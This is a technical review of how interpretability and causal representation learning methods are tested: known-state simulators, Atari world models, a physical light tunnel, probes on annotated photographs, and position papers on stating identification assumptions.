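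Singh also found that an effect measured with careful controls may occur in only one model. Straight-line distances ignore walls, so a planner that relies on them might do worse when the goal is in the other room. Singh matched 110 pairs of goals by distance, registered the design in advance, and confirmed that a planner with access to the true positions could reach every goal. The earlier model reached 79 per cent of goals in the same room and 40 per cent of those in the other. Correcting the scale of the actions supplied to the earlier model shrank this gap from 39 points to 13. The corrected model had a gap of −6 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. It reached few goals in either room, which could have hidden a real difference, but the results rule out a gap as large as the original one.

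### Control with individual variables

A rotated copy of the true state is enough for a planner that uses distances, but it is less convenient for a component that can read or change only a few coordinates. DSReg should help there because it searches for the rotation that separates the variables. Zheng and colleagues tested it on encoders trained on rendered images with eight independent factors. Each factor controlled the brightness of a different part of the picture in one set of images and moved a different object along its own lane in the other.

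| Measure | Brightness, before DSReg | Brightness, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² of linear probe | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| MCC | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| R² using one coordinate per factor | −0.08 | 0.88 | −0.14 | 0.90 |

The linear probe's score did not change, as expected after a rotation. The results in the last row use a few labelled examples to pick the best coordinate for each factor and fit a straight line to it. DSReg matched the best rotation that could be found using the true factors as labels. But the images suit the method because each factor affects its own part of the picture, whereas in a photograph many factors can affect the same pixels.

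To test control, Zheng and colleagues fitted a simple model of the dynamics to only 64 recorded transitions, allowing each predicted coordinate to depend on just two inputs. A planner used this model to choose among recorded action sequences. DSReg reduced the relative error in the final state from 0.63 to 0.52. In a similar test with one input per coordinate, the R² of predictions five steps ahead rose from 0.74 to 0.81. These gains depend on the limit on inputs, because an ordinary linear regression with access to every coordinate can undo the mixing and would predict equally well before and after the rotation.

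The editing tests used TwoRoom, PushT and a task in which a robot arm slides a puck. Zheng and colleagues picked the coordinate that differed most between a start frame and a goal frame, changed only that coordinate, and retrieved the closest recorded frame. An edit succeeded if the intended property changed and the others stayed nearly the same. DSReg improved the results in all three environments. But the representation was the true state multiplied by a random rotation, not the output of a trained encoder, so it met the theorem's main requirement by construction. The tests show that separate variables are useful for editing, and that DSReg can find them when the representation is ideal. It is untested whether edits would work as well with an encoder trained on these environments.

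### Interventions on learned Atari simulators

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* examines two learned simulators: IRIS, which predicts video frames as sequences of tokens, and DIAMOND, which generates them by removing noise. The true positions of the ball and paddle come from the game's memory.

In Breakout, linear probes on IRIS recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 and the paddle's position with an R² above 0.99. The paddle result is not evidence of learning, since a linear probe on the raw pixels does equally well. For the ball, the raw pixels gave an R² of −1.31 and an untrained network gave −1.21, but these baselines may be artificially low, which would exaggerate the trained network's advantage. The probes were evidently overfitting, since those trained on shuffled labels scored about −0.5, when a well-regularised probe should score about 0. Most of the information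 about the ball also came from the part of IRIS that encodes single images, where R² was 0.83. The transformer that predicts the future added only 0.02.

The study intervened by shifting IRIS's activations along each probe's direction by increasing amounts and measuring how much the predicted tokens changed. Larger shifts produced larger changes, with a correlation of about 0.97, and the study concludes that the network uses these representations. But a large enough shift in almost any direction would disturb a network's predictions, and the study reports no comparison with random directions. It also measures only the size of the change. To show that IRIS uses its representation of the ball, an experimenter would have to shift the ball's encoded position to the left and find that the ball moves left in the predicted frame while the paddle and bricks stay where they are. The experimenter can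 easily check this by moving the real ball the same amount in the game's memory and comparing the two frames.

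## From known-state tests to physical systems and pretrained models

Most people who use interpretability methods want to apply them to systems whose latent state nobody can read. Success in a simulator supports this use only if the new system resembles the simulator in whatever made the method work. That is hard to judge when a method's developers also generate its test data, because such data tend to satisfy the method's assumptions. A physical apparatus with known inputs is a useful intermediate case because the experimenter knows the latent state, but physics determines how it produces the observations.

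### A light tunnel with five known inputs

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested three methods on a light tunnel, a long box in which a camera views a coloured lamp through two rotating polarising filters. The latent state consists of five inputs that the experimenter sets: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the filters. The observations are the camera's images and readings from sensors for light, electric current and the filter angles.

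The amount of light that passes through both filters is proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), plus a small constant because real filters leak. This depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the filter frames form a halo around the image that reveals each angle separately. Different inputs therefore give different images, as many identifiability theorems require. A small network trained with the true inputs as labels recovered them from new images with an R² of 0.976 on one dataset and 0.914 on another, so the images contain the information needed to infer the inputs.

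The real images also contain noise from the lamp, which flickers 2,000 times a second, and from the camera. The filter angles affect how much both matter. To test whether such details affect the methods, Gamella and colleagues trained another network to produce a noiseless image from the five inputs, and ran each method on both real and simulated data.

A computer program drew the inputs from distributions that satisfied each method's assumptions. The tunnel experiment therefore tests only assumptions about the mixing function. The Reacher experiment instead kept the rendering the same and changed the distribution of the latent state.

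### Three methods on real and simulated data

The contrastive method compares ordinary images with images taken after the experimenter has shifted one input, and it should recover each input separately, along with the causal links among the inputs. CITRIS learns from a long sequence of images and a record of which input, if any, the experimenter reset at each step. It assigns a group of activations to each input, so a perfect result would be 1 in the second row of the table and 0 in the third.

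| Method and score | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method, MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| CITRIS, average R² for an input from its own activations | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, highest R² for an input from other activations | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method worked fairly well on the simulated images but failed on the real ones, where its recovery score never exceeded 0.36 across 54 combinations of settings. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise, because the method has to detect small shifts in the latent state and its implementation assumes a noiseless mixing function. The supervised network did well, so the noise cannot have destroyed much information. But the simulated images also lack some of the halo's fine detail, so the comparison does not isolate noise as the cause. Averaging many exposures of the same scene would reduce the noise while keeping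 the detail.

CITRIS failed on both kinds of data, so the real images cannot be the main reason for its failure. The experimenters varied all five inputs independently in the final test, so correlated inputs do not explain the R² of 0.62 in the third row. The network had encoded information about at least one input in the wrong group. CITRIS's developers had used the true inputs to choose among versions of the model, but Gamella and colleagues skipped this step because nobody would have those inputs in practice. Scores from earlier in training did not suggest that skipping it made the result worse.

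The third method works with several "views", groups of observations that depend on different inputs, and should recover the inputs that two views share. From the images and the first two light sensors, it recovered the three colours well, even though different colours can produce similar sensor readings, which violates an assumption of the theorem. From the images and one filter's angle sensor, it should have recovered that filter's angle. The sensor's encoder learned the angle but the image encoder did not, although this task looks easier because the sensor reading is almost a linear function of the angle. When Gamella and colleagues trained the same image encoder with labels, it recovered the angles with an R² of 0.993. The architecture could therefore extract the angles, but it did not learn to do so with the multiview objective. Results on the simulated images were similar.

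### What a failure in the tunnel predicts

Gamella and colleagues argue that only a negative result is truly informative, because a method that fails in such a simple, controlled system will probably fail in more complex ones, whereas a success might not carry over. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a latent variable can be hard to find for reasons other than the system's complexity. The filter angles leave a subtle trace in the images, and a more complex system could have variables that are easier to see.

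The contrastive method's results show that success on a close simulation may not carry over to the real system. The other two methods had trouble even with the simulation, although Gamella and colleagues had checked their code by reproducing the original synthetic experiments. Those methods' difficulty was in moving to any new dataset, real or simulated. The researchers could not determine whether the cause was a violated assumption, the architecture or too little data.

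Transfer from synthetic data to the tunnel can succeed when the problem is easier. The model in *CDFM* (2026) was trained entirely on synthetic causal mechanisms and performed strongly at inferring the tunnel's causal graph from measured variables. It received these variables as separate numbers, whereas the methods above had to find them in pixels first. The tunnel can also provide a known state for testing pretrained networks. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) uses images from the tunnel to train linear probes on the representations of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions.

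### Photographs with annotated factors

Ordinary photographs have no recorded latent state, so Klindt and colleagues tested a consequence of their theorem instead. If LeJEPA linearly recovers the variables behind an image, linear probes should predict properties that people have labelled. They used ImageNet-X, which has yes-or-no labels for 17 factors, such as pose and background, on 43,603 photographs. Most of these labels record how a photograph differs from typical pictures of the same kind of object, so a positive label for pose means that the pose is unusual and does not give an angle.

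The table shows accuracy on balanced data, where guessing would score 0.5. The averages cover the nine factors with more than 1,000 balanced examples. LeJEPA, iBOT and DINO had the same architecture and training images, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on at least a hundred times as much data.

| Source of the features | Average | Shape | Pose | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 0.677 | 0.737 | 0.605 | 0.594 |
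| DINOv2 | 0.656 | 0.709 | 0.598 | 0.576 |
| DINOv3 | 0.645 | 0.657 | 0.589 | 0.578 |
| iBOT | 0.628 | 0.661 | 0.583 | 0.570 |
| DINO | 0.589 | 0.590 | 0.559 | 0.559 |
| Untrained network | 0.545 | 0.552 | 0.530 | 0.532 |
| Raw pixels | 0.533 | 0.575 | 0.516 | 0.517 |

Training made these properties easier to read. However, the probe in the pixel baseline received only 64 features from a random linear map of the pixels, so a probe on the full image would be a stricter control. The comparison between trained networks may also favour LeJEPA, because its probes used the 64 outputs that its objective acts on, while probes of the other networks used the 64 leading principal components of a larger representation. Klindt and colleagues note that this reduction discards more from DINO and iBOT.

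Labels like these can stand in for latent variables when comparing networks, since every network is tested on the same photographs with the same annotation errors, but they are poorly suited to testing whether one network has recovered the latent state. An accuracy of 0.605 for pose could mean that LeJEPA barely represents pose, that annotators disagree about which poses are unusual, or that no direction in the activations corresponds to "unusual". More flexible probes improved accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03, but this does not show which explanation is right because label noise limits those probes too.

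An experimenter cannot change only the background of an existing photograph, so a probe for background may instead be detecting the kind of animal. Reverse prediction would not help, because seventeen yes-or-no labels describe so little of a photograph.

The theorem requires LeJEPA's outputs to be Gaussian, which Klindt and colleagues could check without labels. The outputs' distance from a Gaussian was 0.0049, compared with 0.25 for the layer that feeds into them and 0.00003 for a true Gaussian sample of the same size. The condition therefore holds approximately. The theorem also requires the world's latent variables to be Gaussian, and they acknowledge that nobody can determine this from observations alone.

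### Claims relative to the available interactions

If researchers cannot access the true latent state, they need another standard for judging claims about a network. In their position paper on causality, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to know (the estimand), the interventions they allow, and the equivalence class of explanations they cannot distinguish with their evidence.

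A researcher could replace the claim that a layer of a language model "represents refusal" with a narrower one that an experiment can test. The narrower claim would state how much adding a particular vector to that layer's activations changes the model's refusal rate, on average, over a stated set of prompts. The equivalence class then includes other explanations of why the vector works. For example, the vector might carry a concept of refusal, or a broader concept of danger that also leads to refusals.

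Joshi and colleagues also propose treating concepts as relative to the interactions available to the investigator. In their example, a magnet can distinguish a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one, but looking at them or weighing them cannot. For language models, they give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. A method with a valid guarantee will then recover a feature for the combination, not for either concept alone.

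On this view, we should ask whether a representation determines enough for its intended use. The table combines suggestions from three papers. A confounder is a variable that influences both a treatment and its outcome.

| Intended use | What may remain undetermined | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no classification | Any invertible linear mix, plus a constant | Joshi and colleagues |
| Steering a concept | Mixing within the block of activations that carries the concept | Joshi and colleagues |
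| Editing a single piece of knowledge | Order, and a transformation of each variable alone | Joshi and colleagues |
| Planning by distance | A rotation or reflection | Klindt and colleagues |
| Adjusting for confounders | Any invertible function of the confounders together | Yao and colleagues |
| Estimating an average effect on a latent outcome | Nothing, without further information | Yao and colleagues |

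The steering and editing rows are proposals. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question which equivalence classes are enough in practice. The confounder row also depends on an adjustment flexible enough to undo the function, since a linear regression on a strongly curved version of a confounder would remove only part of the confounder's influence.

This standard is hard to meet for pretrained language models. An identifiability theorem specifies its equivalence class, but nobody has derived such a class for most of these models, so researchers can list only the alternative explanations they have thought of. Planted-concept tests show that this list can easily be too short, because sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations well from directions that matched almost none of the true ones.

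### Whether papers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, make the related demand that interpretability papers state the assumptions under which their evidence supports a causal claim. They follow econometrics, where papers on the effect of a policy normally do this. Activation patching, for example, replaces some activations with those from another input. Concluding that the patched components are the mechanism behind a behaviour requires assuming that no other pathway contributes and that the patch does not activate a normally dormant pathway. The size of the patch's effect does not test either assumption.

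Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section devoted to such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation score, such as the effect of removing a component, as support for a causal claim without discussing the assumptions that connect the two, and three did so partially. Lin and Liu selected the papers deliberately, and a single coder judged them all, so these figures do not estimate how common the practice is.

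In a second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers. Lin and Liu report that none of these had a dedicated section either, but the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. This result adds little, because an abstract would rarely reveal whether the main text contains such a section. Either 19 or 26 of the papers relied on a validation score, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. The coders agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

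The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu propose that a paper should state whether its claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. Their example is some work on sparse autoencoders that assumed, without saying so, that the method finds a network's own set of features. Leask and colleagues later found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. If the earlier papers had stated the assumption, readers could have looked for this problem.

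### Judging a probe by its performance in use

One objection is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. Lin and Liu accept this for papers that avoid causal language. Nanda and colleagues made a fuller case for the objection in December 2025. In Joshi and colleagues' summary, researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would bring them closer to a real goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. By that standard, researchers can justify a probe by its performance without making any claim about true latent variables.

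Results from the light tunnel give this view some support. The methods with theoretical guarantees mostly failed there, while a small network trained on 5,000 labelled images recovered all five inputs almost perfectly. Gamella and colleagues warn against comparing the two approaches, because only the supervised network had labels. But someone who has labels, and whose camera will keep producing similar images, can simply use the supervised network. The same applies to probes used for exploration, where a wrong lead does little harm, and to probes whose users can regularly check a sample of predictions against the truth.

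However, the test has to measure how well a representation serves its intended use, and accuracy often does not. In their paper on T-MEX, Yao and colleagues examine videos of ants from an experiment in which biologists randomly chose which ants to expose to a pathogen. A classifier marks the frames in which ants groom each other, and the biologists want to know how exposure changes the amount of grooming.

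Suppose that exposed ants groom in 30 per cent of frames and unexposed ants in 20 per cent, so the true effect is 10 percentage points. The table shows the results two classifiers would give, each 90 per cent accurate in both groups.

| Classifier's errors | Exposed | Not exposed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabels 10% of grooming frames and 10% of other frames | 34% | 26% | 8 points |
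| Only false alarms with exposed ants, only misses with the others | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

The second classifier triples the effect because its errors depend on the exposure. T-MEX can detect this by testing whether the classifier's output varies with exposure when the true behaviour is fixed. Yao and colleagues computed the T-MEX score for 2,400 models. Among those with more than 80 per cent accuracy, the models that failed the test gave significantly more biased estimates of the effect. Passing does not guarantee an unbiased estimate, since the first classifier would pass and still understate the effect.

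Even a test of the right task may stop being informative when the distribution changes, though some changes are easy to allow for. Suppose a probe detects 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. On test data with equal numbers of each, 95 per cent of its warnings are correct. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful in practice, fewer than 2 per cent of its warnings will be correct, although neither the network nor the probe has changed. An engineer can predict this drop with simple arithmetic, without knowing what information the probe uses.

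A change in how variables correlate is harder to foresee. In the earlier example with z₁ and z₂, both probes looked useful until the variables became independent, and then one failed far worse than the other. An engineer could have predicted this only by knowing what each representation encoded or by collecting some data in which the variables varied separately.

Joshi and colleagues' main reply to the pragmatic view is that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail on the real goal. They cite work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes on sparse autoencoder features failed under a change of distribution, and argue that identifiability theory makes such failures predictable. So far, however, they have used the theory to explain failures that others had already found. They leave testing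 whether it can predict which changes will make a method fail for future work.
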